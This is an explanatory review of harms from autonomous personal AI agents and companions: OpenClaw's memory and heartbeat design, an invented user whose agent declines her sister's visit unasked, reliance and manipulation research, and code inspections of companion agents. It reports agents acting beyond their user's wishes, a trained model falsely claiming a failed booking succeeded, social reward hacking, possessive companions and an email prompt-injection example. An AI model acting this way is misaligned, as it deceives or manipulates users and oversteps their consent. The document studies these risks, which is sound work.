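# Harms from autonomous AI agents that act without supervision and keep up relationships with users

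## What these agents are and how they differ from chatbots

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a user's goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line, with some freedom to decide how. An ordinary chatbot replies when someone types, then does nothing until that person types again. Developers now give some agents long-term records about their users and timers that start them when nobody is present, and some people keep up friendships or romances with these agents. An agent that acts without supervision can send or delete things before anyone notices. Users can come to rely too heavily on an agent that keeps up a relationship with them, or be manipulated through it. Some systems now both act unsupervised and keep up relationships. Most research on emotional reliance has so far tested chatbots, and the research on agents is newer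 and smaller, so it matters whether a finding concerns chatbots or agents.

### Assistants and companions

An AI companion is a conversational system that people use for a continuing social or emotional relationship. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li et al., 2026) contrasts such systems with ones that only answer questions or help with separate tasks. Some companions are dedicated products, such as Replika and Character.AI. Others start as general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and become companions when a user gives them a persona and a shared history and keeps the relationship going. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) uses the term "agentic AI companion" for a companion that also has the features of an agent: persistent memory, background activity, unprompted messages and connected tools.

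Assistants and companions overlap in how people use them. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which combined a survey of 202 people with 30 interviews of heavy users of the chatbots ChatGPT and Replika, found people writing with Replika's help and confiding in ChatGPT, the reverse of how the two products are marketed. Among agents, the overlap extends to the code. Feng and colleagues compared four open-source companion systems with four assistants and found that both groups used the same mechanisms for memory, timed wake-ups and outreach, but for different purposes. The groups differ in configuration, meaning the code, prompts, permissions and defaults that determine what an agent may remember, start and do. A description of a personal assistant therefore also covers most of how an agentic companion works.

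### How a personal agent works

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computer or server. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its centre as a gateway, a program that runs continuously, stays connected to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other channels, and passes incoming messages to a language model. Users talk to the agent in the same apps they use to talk to friends. When given a task, the model repeatedly reasons about the next step, acts through a tool and reads the result. The details below come mostly from the developers' documentation, which describes how they intend the program to run, and individual installations vary.

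**Memory.** The model keeps nothing from one session to the next. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, the template of standing instructions for the model, includes the line "You wake up fresh each session." Continuity comes from plain text files in a folder. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, USER.md holds the user's preferences, communication style and relationships, MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and dated notes hold what happened on a given day. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that runs such agents, explains that another file, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality and values. The OpenClaw instructions require the agent to read these files before it responds. The model receives their text along with the new message, so something the user said months earlier can affect its reply.

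The agent writes many of these records itself. Before the program condenses a long conversation, it runs a silent extra turn that reminds the model to save anything important. Later, a scheduled job that the developers call "dreaming", which is on by default, scores recent material, partly by how often the agent has looked it up, and moves what passes the thresholds into MEMORY.md. The user can open and edit every file, but the agent can rely on a file that the user hasn't reviewed.

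**The heartbeat.** Files have no effect until something starts the model. In a chatbot, the user does this. An agent can also have a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the model at intervals even when the user has sent nothing. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents the spring 2026 design, in which the program normally sent the model a fixed prompt every thirty minutes. The prompt instructed the model to read a checklist and, if nothing needed attention, to answer with a code word that the program then discarded. The program inserted this prompt where a user's message would go. Hermes, another agent, works the same way. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the timer's text fires as "a normal user turn". So when an agent seems to act of its own accord, it is often responding to a prompt that software has just sent.

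OpenClaw's developers have since changed the setup so that a new user's agent can message her first by default. In the spring design, the timer ran, but the agent sent no messages unless the user had chosen a destination. Now, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, first setup creates a job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every thirty minutes, waits until the agent is idle and sends any result to the owner's direct messages. The owner can edit the job, switch it off or delete it permanently.

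**Proactive contact.** Whether the agent sends a message when it wakes up depends largely on instructions in plain English. As of July 2026, the OpenClaw template lists four reasons to contact the user: an important email, a calendar event less than two hours away, an interesting find, and more than eight hours since the agent last wrote. The eight-hour rule applies even when the agent has nothing to report. The agent is also supposed to stay quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 and whenever the user is clearly busy. A May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Memory overview* also described "inferred commitments", which are follow-ups that the agent picks up from a passing remark, such as a mention of an interview the next day.

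**Tools and permissions.** OpenClaw has tools for reading files, operating a browser, sending messages and running automations, and add-ons called skills extend this range, according to Jin and colleagues. The template lets the agent read files, search the web and check calendars freely, but tells it to ask before it sends email, posts in public or does anything else that leaves the machine. These instructions are only requests to the model, so hard limits have to come from permissions, and the defaults allow the owner's agent to do a good deal. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to a sealed-off environment, is off by default, and commands run on the user's machine without asking her. The developers consider this the right setting for a trusted personal assistant and offer approval prompts as an option, according to OpenClaw's guidance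 on security audits. The defaults are stricter with strangers. On most chat channels, an unknown sender gets a pairing code and the agent does not process the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

### The same week with a chatbot and with an agent

Ruth, an invented user, illustrates the difference. She has recently moved to a new city, has a job interview on Thursday and has just quarrelled with her sister.

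Suppose first that Ruth has a chatbot. On Monday evening she describes the quarrel, asks what interviewers in her field tend to ask, and gets sensible answers. On Tuesday she doesn't open it, and the chatbot does nothing. On Wednesday she rehearses for an hour, then asks for a draft apology to her sister, which she never sends. After the interview on Thursday she tells the chatbot how it went. If the product stores memories, the reply may refer back to Monday. But Ruth starts every exchange, and nothing the chatbot writes reaches anyone else unless she sends it.

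If Ruth has an agent instead, she has the same conversation on Monday in her messaging app, and adds that the agent can deal with her routine mail and calendar this week. It saves the date of the interview, the quarrel, and its own interpretation that Ruth finds her sister draining. On Tuesday, while she is at work from nine to six, the timer runs the model eighteen times. During one run, it finds an email from the employer asking to move the interview to nine o'clock, checks the calendar and accepts. Ruth is pleased when she sees it. By early evening on Wednesday, the agent has written nothing for more than eight hours, so it sends a message asking how she feels about tomorrow. She is glad to get it, and they talk until eleven. On Friday, her sister emails to suggest a visit on Sunday. The agent reads the email before Ruth does, checks its notes and sends a polite refusal in her name.

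Ruth finds out on Saturday. She can correct the note and withdraw the permission, but her sister has already read the refusal.

The same model could be behind both weeks, and it need not be malicious or unusually capable to act as it did in the second. The weeks differ in autonomy level, which is how much an agent does between points of human involvement and is set by how the agent is deployed. If Ruth had required approval for outgoing mail, the refusal would have waited as a draft and she would have deleted it. A chatbot could also have made the mistake about her sister, but it would have appeared as a sentence on the screen, and Ruth could have objected. Here the agent acted on its note days after the conversation that produced it, affecting a third person, and Ruth saw neither the note nor the act. The Wednesday message is harder to judge because it helped her on a lonely evening, but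 it also meant that the agent could start a conversation whether or not she wanted one.

### Reliance, harm and manipulation

Ruth's talk on Wednesday is an instance of emotional reliance, which Nguyen and colleagues define as the extent to which a person turns to an AI for comfort and help managing feelings. They do not treat it as a problem in itself, since attachment or affection towards an AI can be meaningful and leave a person's well-being and autonomy intact. They call it emotional overreliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. The person may find it hard to stop, hand important decisions to the system, or put the AI ahead of the people around them. Hours of use are not enough to identify overreliance, because someone who chats every evening and also sees friends may be in less trouble than someone who uses the system briefly but cannot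 make a small decision without it.

Ruth relied on the agent in a different way when she handed over her mailbox. This was cognitive reliance, which means leaving to an AI the judgment, skill or supervision that a person used to exercise. Research on AI decision aids has a fairly clear threshold for too much of it. As Nguyen and colleagues summarise that work, a user has relied too much once she accepts a wrong or harmful output. When a user relies on an AI for comfort, there is no correct answer to check against, so Nguyen and colleagues look for a change in the character of the reliance instead of an amount. The LLM-D12 questionnaire also measures instrumental dependency, which concerns tasks, separately from relational dependency, which is emotional. Cognitive reliance goes further with an agent than with a chatbot, because the user may stop checking what the system does as well as what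 it tells her.

Relational harm is a bad consequence that arises within or through a relationship with an AI. Earlier research, which Nguyen and colleagues draw on, sorts this harm by whether it affects the user's own psychological state, a particular relationship such as a marriage, or the user's wider circle, which may shrink. Overreliance is a way of using the system, while relational harm is a consequence, and either can occur without the other. The refused visit is a borderline case that chatbot researchers have little reason to consider. It damaged a particular relationship and grew out of something Ruth had confided to the agent, but it could have happened without her being emotionally overreliant on the agent.

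Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting her judgment, while persuasion gives her reasons she can weigh. (Some researchers call both "persuasion" and distinguish the rational kind from the manipulative kind.) Suppose Ruth writes on Wednesday night that she is going out with colleagues. An agent that reminds her of her nine o'clock interview, and that she has said she sleeps badly after late nights, is persuading her. If it replies, "I'll just wait here alone, then," it is exploiting her guilt, which is unfounded because nobody is waiting. Accurate reminders can also be manipulative if a system times them for when a person is least able to resist. A good argument may change a person's mind completely, so effectiveness doesn't distinguish manipulation from persuasion. The definition leaves open whether the system intends anything, so researchers can look for manipulation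 in a model's outputs without first settling that question.

### How many people use them

Nearly all the available figures concern chatbots, and they vary with the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share using them for emotional support at about one in five among adults under 30. Nguyen and colleagues cite survey figures showing that 12% of US teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

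*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger number, classing 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". The polling firm YouGov screened an online sample of 4,031 people in May 2026 and gave the full questionnaire to the 1,000 who qualified. People qualified if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, which ranged from romantic chat to simple amusement. Amusement was the most common, at 66% of the group. One in five had turned to AI when lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%. The 31% who consider their chatbot a friend make up about 8% of adult internet users. The survey also supports the overlap between assistants and companions, since 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI.

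Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with such a companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. According to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), close to half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have tried an AI chatbot or companion, though that figure covers any use at all.

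No survey of similar quality appears to have counted the people who run a personal agent with a heartbeat and permission to act, or those who treat one as a friend or partner. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own agentic companions. Nine described the agent as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before they started.

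## Arguments for why autonomy and attachment would make harm worse

Ruth's second week went wrong because her agent acted without her, using something she had confided to it. Some researchers have argued that autonomy makes AI systems more likely to do harm, and others have argued the same about attachment. Most of this work is conceptual, with researchers inferring what may go wrong from a system's design and training. Where they cite evidence about people, it nearly always concerns chatbots. Several of the arguments below are written as numbered premises, and a premise is marked "empirical" if observation could show it to be false.

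### Giving up control

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination. People give the system a goal without specifying the method. Its actions affect the world with no person in between. It behaves as if its purpose were to achieve a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Ruth's agent clearly has the first two, since nobody told it how to handle routine mail and its refusal went straight to her sister. A factory robot may run for months without an operator and still lack agency in this sense, because it affects only the product it is making. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

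1. People give an agent a goal and leave the method open (true by definition).
2. Some methods that meet the stated goal do harm that nobody foresaw (empirical).
3. People prevent less of this harm when no one reviews an action before it takes effect (empirical).
4. Therefore, other things being equal, a more agentic system does more harm.

There is good evidence for the claim about unforeseen methods, though some of the clearest comes from games. A system trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners drove in endless circles, which earned a high score without finishing the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. Chan and colleagues also worry about harms that build up too slowly for anyone to notice. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped to raise housing costs across the United States. They also expect that groups may hand over decisions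 to these systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people collectively have less say in how they live. Some critics fear that calling software an agent excuses its makers. Chan and colleagues reply that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does damage.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control users give up, the more risks arise. It ranks systems on five levels by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks a tool and its settings, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. An OpenClaw agent comes close to the top level because it is free to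 run commands by default.

Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements about agents from surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them by the value at stake. They judge that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with autonomy, though the benefits for helpfulness and efficiency can grow too. But even the simplest system, they argue, can seem human enough for people to become emotionally entangled with it. By their analysis, a chatbot with no tools or timer already carries the risk of attachment. They found no clear benefit to full autonomy, and conclude that developers should instead build systems that people keep some control over.

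The five levels describe who controls the program, which is only part of what matters. Ruth's agent would sit at the same level whether or not she had to approve outgoing mail. But requiring approval can fail to provide real oversight. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, points out that a supervisor must be able to see the relevant events and have the power to intervene. It adds that constant requests for consent may only teach people to click through, as cookie banners did.

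If the argument about control is right, running the same model on the same tasks with fewer points of review should cause more harm, and people should take longer to notice it. But if reviewers approve almost everything, removing them will change little. If an agent makes fewer mistakes than the tired person it replaces, total harm could fall even though that person has given up control.

### When a relationship changes what the user wants

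AI alignment research tries to make systems do what people want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, object that a continuing relationship with a system changes what a person wants. People perceive a relationship, on their account, when each side's behaviour affects the other, when a substitute would not do, and when past exchanges shape later ones. Persistent memory provides the continuity, and an agent that takes over tasks gives its user further reasons to depend on that particular system. The system need not feel anything, because the user's perception is enough to affect her. From this they draw a problem for alignment:

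1. Developers optimise a system to satisfy its users, judging by ratings or behaviour (empirical).
2. A continuing relationship changes the user's preferences and her judgment of the system (empirical).
3. Some of these changes make her easier to satisfy without making her better off (empirical, but it also depends on what counts as better off).
4. Therefore a system can score well by changing the user when it should be serving her.

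In what Kirk and colleagues call "social reward hacking", a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences or perceptions in ways that raise a short-term score, such as conversation length, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Flattery is an existing example, which training on approval can produce as a by-product. Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because its effects are then harder to identify than an attack.

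*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the problem mathematically. The usual model of sequential decisions has a single reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores each move from state s to state s′ through action a. The paper uses a family of functions R(s, a, s′; θ), where θ stands for the person's current preferences, which the AI's actions can change. The same event can then score differently as θ changes. Suppose Ruth skips an evening with colleagues to talk to her agent. In January she would have considered that a loss, but by June she considers it a pleasure. A system that serves her June preferences has a reason to bring them about, while one that serves her January preferences would hold her to wishes she may have outgrown for good reasons. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment and finds that each either may fail to prevent undesirable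 influence or is too cautious to be practical. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question to populations whose values shift over time.

It is less certain that attachment gives a system influence. Kirk and colleagues rely on studies showing that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which ChatGPT users who credited the chatbot with knowledge and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. The study doesn't refute the premise, because it was correlational and seeing feelings in a chatbot is different from being attached to it. To test the premise directly, researchers would have to follow people with AI companions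 for months, compare them with similar people who have none, and ask whether they endorse the ways they have changed. Kirk's later four-week trial, covered under "Experiments on reliance and loneliness", is a step toward such a test.

Attachment may also lead people to give up more control. Jenkins and colleagues expect that as people come to depend on an agent, they will disclose more to it and rely on it more, perhaps too gradually to notice. Someone fond of her agent might give it access to her email and stop checking what it sends. Giving up control could also weaken attachment, since she would have fewer occasions to talk to an agent that handles her email without involving her. Researchers could find out which is more common by comparing users' attachment with the permissions they grant and how often they review the agent's actions.

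### Four traits of companions

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) links particular traits of companions to their likely causes and to the harms they could lead to. It presents each link as a hypothesis for others to test and analyses four traits in detail.

**No natural endpoint.** Human relationships end through death, distance or changing lives, but an AI companion can last indefinitely. A user who feels that it needs her may keep spending time and money on it out of guilt when she would rather stop. Knox and colleagues quote a Reddit post in which a Replika user worried about how the companion would manage if the user could no longer talk to it. If guilt does keep people from leaving, some who want to cut down will say they continue for the companion's sake. They should also find it easier to leave a product that offers a good ending. Some Tamagotchis,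 the virtual pets of the 1990s, had such an ending, in which they grew up, found a partner and moved out, but neglected ones died, which upset the children who kept them.

**Product withdrawal.** A company can also end the relationship without the user's consent, by closing the service or changing the companion's character, and leave the user grieving. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion. After an update made it colder, the user felt rejected, grieved and left. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack on finding the site unavailable. Posts like these show that such reactions happen, but not how often. Researchers could estimate that better by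 comparing users before and after an announced closure, with users of a service that stays open as a control group. Users may be less exposed to this harm if their agent, like OpenClaw, keeps its memories in files on their own computer, although a change of model could still alter how the companion talks.

**Attachment anxiety.** Some companions behave like an insecure partner, sending anxious messages or objecting when the user mentions other people. The user then sees less of her friends to avoid upsetting the companion, and her human relationships suffer. Knox and colleagues suggest several causes, including training that rewards engagement, jealous dialogue in the training text, and users who choose possessive characters. An early Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and that he was in love with it. A chatbot can send such messages only while the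 user is talking to it, but a heartbeat would let an agent send them while she is out with friends. An experiment could randomly assign people to a companion that reacts to "I'm going out" with either distress or encouragement, then measure how much time they spend with others.

**Inviting protectiveness.** When a companion expresses fear or suffering, people may want to protect it. They may then feel distress on its behalf or make important decisions around its supposed needs. The harm could reach beyond the user if people refuse to switch off a system they believe is dangerous, which Knox and colleagues call the "empathic shutdown problem". In one experiment they cite, participants were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it had objected to being turned off, and many gave compassion as their reason. That robot was harmless, so the experiment doesn't show what people would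 do if leaving it on carried a risk. Knox and colleagues leave open whether some AI systems might deserve protection.

These paths use a broad definition of harm, under which a companion harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. For example, a possessive companion might comfort a lonely man and leave him better off overall than he would be with none. It still harms him if a version without the possessiveness would have left him better off. This standard is useful for designers, but it can't be used to determine whether companions do more harm than good.

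### How training can reward reliance without intent

A system can come to foster reliance even if nobody wants it to. Three conditions are enough: its replies affect whether people approve or return, the developer rewards approval or return, and training finds the replies that are rewarded most. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question. An example with invented numbers shows how they combine.

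Ruth, still upset about her sister, writes to an AI companion. Reply A helps her draft an apology and suggests she phone her sister. It scores 1.0 today, with a 0.4 chance that she returns tomorrow, because the quarrel is largely settled. Reply B soothes her, leaves the quarrel unresolved and tells her that nobody else understands her so well. It scores 0.8 today, with a 0.9 chance that she returns tomorrow. A return visit adds 1.0.

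| Toy example | Reward today | Expected reward from a return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 1.0 | 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Reply B | 0.8 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9 | 1.7 |

Reply A scores higher than reply B if only today counts (1.0 to 0.8), but B scores higher if the return counts equally (1.7 to 1.4). If the developer gives the return a weight w, A scores 1.0 + 0.4w and B scores 0.8 + 0.9w, so B scores higher whenever w is above 0.4. Training on the total with w above 0.4 would make replies like B more common, even if no one at the company had considered loneliness or reliance.

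The figures don't account for why Ruth comes back, so they would be the same if reply B were the first half of a good language lesson. A developer could subtract a penalty for fostering reliance, and any penalty above 0.3 would put A ahead again. But the developer would first need a way to tell whether a user returns out of reliance or interest.

Chan and colleagues noted that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have a similar incentive, because they can increase engagement by changing what their users like. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a second model for chatbots on Chai, a commercial platform, to predict from users' past behaviour which replies would be engaging. They used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations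 became up to 70% longer, which corresponded to a rise of more than 30% in retention. Neither measure shows whether users stayed because they enjoyed the conversations or because they had become dependent on them.

Training a model only on users' immediate approval can also make it harmful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when the simulated user would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of simulated users would reward this, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their backgrounds and behaved properly with the rest.

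In one of their tests, the model had a booking tool, which made it more like an agent. The tool returned an error that the simulated user couldn't see, and users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. When users see only the agent's report, they end up rewarding convincing reports, even false ones.

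Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and used language models to supply the feedback, so their results show what training can produce but not how often deployed products behave this way. It is also unclear whether a model would learn to single out a group much smaller than the 2% in the simulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI finding that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment, though this is not a measure of susceptibility. A developer could test the argument on a real product by giving some users a companion trained with more weight on return visits. If the argument holds, that companion's replies should leave more problems unresolved, and its users' reliance should rise faster than their satisfaction.

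### Four sources of influence

Training is only one source of influence on an agent's behaviour. Jenkins and colleagues distinguish four and argue that each needs its own safeguards. The examples and remedies in the table are illustrations.

| Source of influence | Example | What a safeguard would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| People using agents on others | Ruth tells her agent to write messages that will make her sister feel guilty | What an agent may do to third parties |
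| Agents steering their own users | The agent brings up the quarrel whenever Ruth plans to visit her sister | The agent's training and standing instructions |
| Attackers | Hidden text in an email leads the agent to recommend a fraudulent landlord | How the agent handles text from strangers |
| Commercial parties | A hotel chain pays to appear first when the agent plans a trip | Contracts, defaults and disclosure |

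The same message can be helpful or manipulative depending on whom it serves. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that prompts someone to stand up. The prompt serves her if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent sends it mainly to meet an insurer's requirements. A researcher can't tell which it is from the message alone, and has to find out who set the goal and what the user knew about it. One test would be to change a sponsor's payment, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's advice changes.

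Commercial influence can also work through ordinary product design. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as a source of mental health support, criticises companies that describe dependency as user misuse while building in features that help to produce it. Testing whether those features produce dependency requires comparing the product with a version that lacks them.

### The case for companionship and long memory

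Some people want company or support and have trouble getting it. If an AI companion can provide part of it, and if the harmful traits come from particular design choices, better-designed companions could do a great deal of good. These are empirical claims, and the first two have some support. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, apparently because users felt heard. They also describe voice agents that help autistic teenagers manage daily routines and practise conversation, and a tabletop robot that helps older people stay in touch with their families. A companion doesn't get tired, and it is available when a therapist or friend is asleep. Even the lack of a natural endpoint has an advantage, since Knox and colleagues concede that bereavement and break-ups cause profound suffering.

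There is a similar case for autonomy. An agent that handles someone's paperwork may give them more time with their family, and a disabled person may gain independence by delegating tasks that would otherwise need a human helper. Having to approve every step would take away much of that benefit.

*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using long memory to build up a person's abilities. Its opening example is an older adult who has missed a dose of medicine. An ordinary agent can send another reminder, and a robot can fetch the pills, but neither reveals whether she forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided not to take it. The proposed agent would gather evidence about events in her life and keep a record that she can correct. It would use this record to predict how she might respond to different kinds of help, choose a proportionate one that she has consented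 to, and learn from the result. It might take over routine, low-risk tasks almost completely, but in learning or emotional support it would explain things and hand work back to her. The proposal measures success by what the person can understand, decide and do over time, and rejects engagement, dependence and maximum automation as measures.

If Ruth's agent worked this way, it might remember that she freezes when interviewers ask about her weaknesses and practice the question with her for several weeks, gradually giving fewer hints. It might also notice that she never sent the apology and ask whether she wanted help with it. Both kinds of help depend on the long-term memory that worries critics of AI companions.

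Ding and colleagues acknowledge that sustained interaction may foster dependence or manipulation, and they include checks for both in the design. The hardest problem may be the agent's predictive model of the person. A system that can forecast how a user will respond to each kind of help can also forecast which reply will bring her back tomorrow, so a company could use the same model to choose that reply. A fair trial would compare people who had used such an agent for some months with similar people who had not, and test what both groups could do without it.

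## What the code and settings of companion agents show

The previous section inferred harms from the design of agents. Researchers can check much of that design in open-source agents by reading the code, prompts and default settings. Feng and colleagues did so for twelve projects. Four were companions (Psycheros, Miru, N.E.K.O and pulse) and four were assistants (Leon, Sentient, OpenClaw and GAIA). The rest were three add-on components and Letta Code, whose documentation presents it for both purposes. For each project, Feng and colleagues traced what the agent stores, who defines its persona, what runs while the user is away, when the agent makes contact and what it can do outside the conversation. They included the assistants for comparison, because if a companion and an assistant have the same timer but use it differently, the difference probably comes from the companion's social purpose.

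Feng and colleagues ran none of the programs, so their findings concern what the software allows or requests, and a running agent might behave differently. They chose the twelve projects for contrast from 93 eligible ones, and could not inspect commercial products, whose code is closed. The comparison shows that certain designs exist, but not how common they are or whether a product such as Replika uses them.

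### What the user said and what the model inferred

Assistants and companions both keep personal records. Sentient, an assistant, stores facts about the user's health and relationships. The two groups differ more in how they decide what to record. The prompt for GAIA, another assistant, instructs the model to rely on the user's statements and ignore anything the assistant said, so that the assistant's guesses aren't later treated as facts. Miru, a companion, stores impressions that the model forms from the dialogue, including the user's emotional triggers. Psycheros, also a companion, uses a model to select memories partly for their emotional tone and their significance to the relationship.

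Suppose Ruth writes that she and her sister have argued again. GAIA's rule allows the agent to save that they argued, while Miru's also allows it to save that Ruth finds her sister draining, which she never said or confirmed. An inference of that kind led Ruth's agent to refuse the visit. Some companions are more careful. In one of its modes, N.E.K.O takes no facts from parts of a conversation where the user was silent, and its prompts instruct the model to preserve the user's corrections.

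Deleting or replacing a record may not remove it. Leon marks a deleted record as deleted but purges it only after a retention period, and pulse and GAIA keep outdated facts alongside their replacements. Ombre Brain, a memory component for companions, imitates human forgetting by scoring memories on importance, emotional intensity and how often the agent has recalled them, then archiving those with low scores. It could therefore keep an intense quarrel that Ruth would like to forget and archive a small detail she wanted the agent to remember.

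Researchers can get a partial view of a closed product if its users ask the company for their data. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users. Only 4% followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember". About half contained psychological information, mostly about what the user wanted. A second language model compared the memories with each user's history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have come from uploaded files that the second model couldn't see. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend.

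### An afternoon away

Both pulse and Sentient can run a model while the user is away and save the result, but they save different things.

In pulse, the heartbeat prompt lets the model choose whether to explore, create something, contact Ruth or rest. Even if the model rests, the program saves an "episode" with a short note, and later heartbeat prompts include these notes. When Ruth returns, the companion may mention its quiet afternoon as if it had had a day of its own, which may encourage her to think it has a mind.

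Sentient checks that Ruth has been idle for long enough, then starts maintenance on its records about her. It merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and may update its general description of her. If the model resolves a contradiction wrongly, she isn't there to object. Its replies that evening may be different, without explanation.

Miru's prompt encourages the model to interpret an absence as a sign of how the user feels. According to the prompt, silence may mean she is holding back, and a long absence may mean she has cooled towards the agent. While the app is running, the variables for the agent's mood and its estimate of the user's mood also shift as the absence grows. If these variables affect how the agent greets her, it could treat an ordinary day at work as a slight. Feng and colleagues see a similar concern in farewell messages that discourage users from leaving (see "Experiments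 on manipulation and persuasion").

A program can also make an agent's self-description change on a schedule. pulse keeps separate accounts of the agent, the user and their relationship, and prompts the model to revise any that has stayed the same for 30 days. After 90 days, the prompt puts more emphasis on growth. A companion may therefore tell Ruth it has grown through knowing her because a scheduled prompt led it to revise its account.

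A program may save such a record without it affecting the user. dylan-heartbeat, an add-on that gives a companion a timer, can save diary entries about times when it sent no message. Feng and colleagues found no code that gives the diary back to the model, so it probably has no effect on later conversations. For each record, a researcher has to check both whether the program uses it again and whether the user can see it.

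An assistant's default settings can also suggest that it has a self. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default personality file from an April 2026 version of OpenClaw. The file begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone."

### Who decides whether to send a message

The assistants usually need a practical reason to interrupt. GAIA acts on its own only for reminders and tasks that it is explicitly tracking, and Sentient uses a model to decide whether a suggestion is worth sending at that moment. Miru can send a light greeting just because of a long silence or an unanswered message. A user can easily dismiss a useless reminder, but ignoring "thinking of you" may feel like rebuffing someone.

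After a set period without a message from the user, dylan-heartbeat prompts the model to choose what to do. To stay silent, the model must output a marker that means "no action". The program normally sends any other text, except diary entries, to the user's phone without human review. If the model wrote, "She's probably busy, so I'll leave her alone," but left out the marker, Ruth could receive that sentence as a notification. Feng and colleagues recommend the opposite default, in which the program sends nothing unless the model explicitly chooses to send a message. A missing marker would then cause a missed message, which is usually the less intrusive mistake.

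Other programs can block or delay the model's messages. Miru checks whether the user has been active recently before it delivers a message, Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours, and N.E.K.O pauses contact after the user says goodbye. These checks can change with an update. When OpenClaw's developers turned heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, they removed the code that suppressed duplicates. Users can now receive repeated updates, according to OpenClaw's migration guide. Findings from inspections like that of Feng and colleagues therefore apply only to the versions inspected.

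A developer can also use a second model call as the check. Ikeda and Ishikawa did this in Lita, a companion they built and nine colleagues used on Slack for about a month (*Where the Evidence Lives*, 2026). One call proposed a thought, and another, instructed to refuse when in doubt, decided whether to send it. Lita sent only 441 of some 57,000 proposed thoughts as unprompted messages, yet two participants complained that it kept returning to the same topics. Users answered 22% of the unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 73% of Lita's replies to messages they had sent. Even so, six of the nine chose its habit of starting conversations as one of the best things about it, so a low reply rate doesn't necessarily mean that users dislike being contacted.

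### What happens after the user says no

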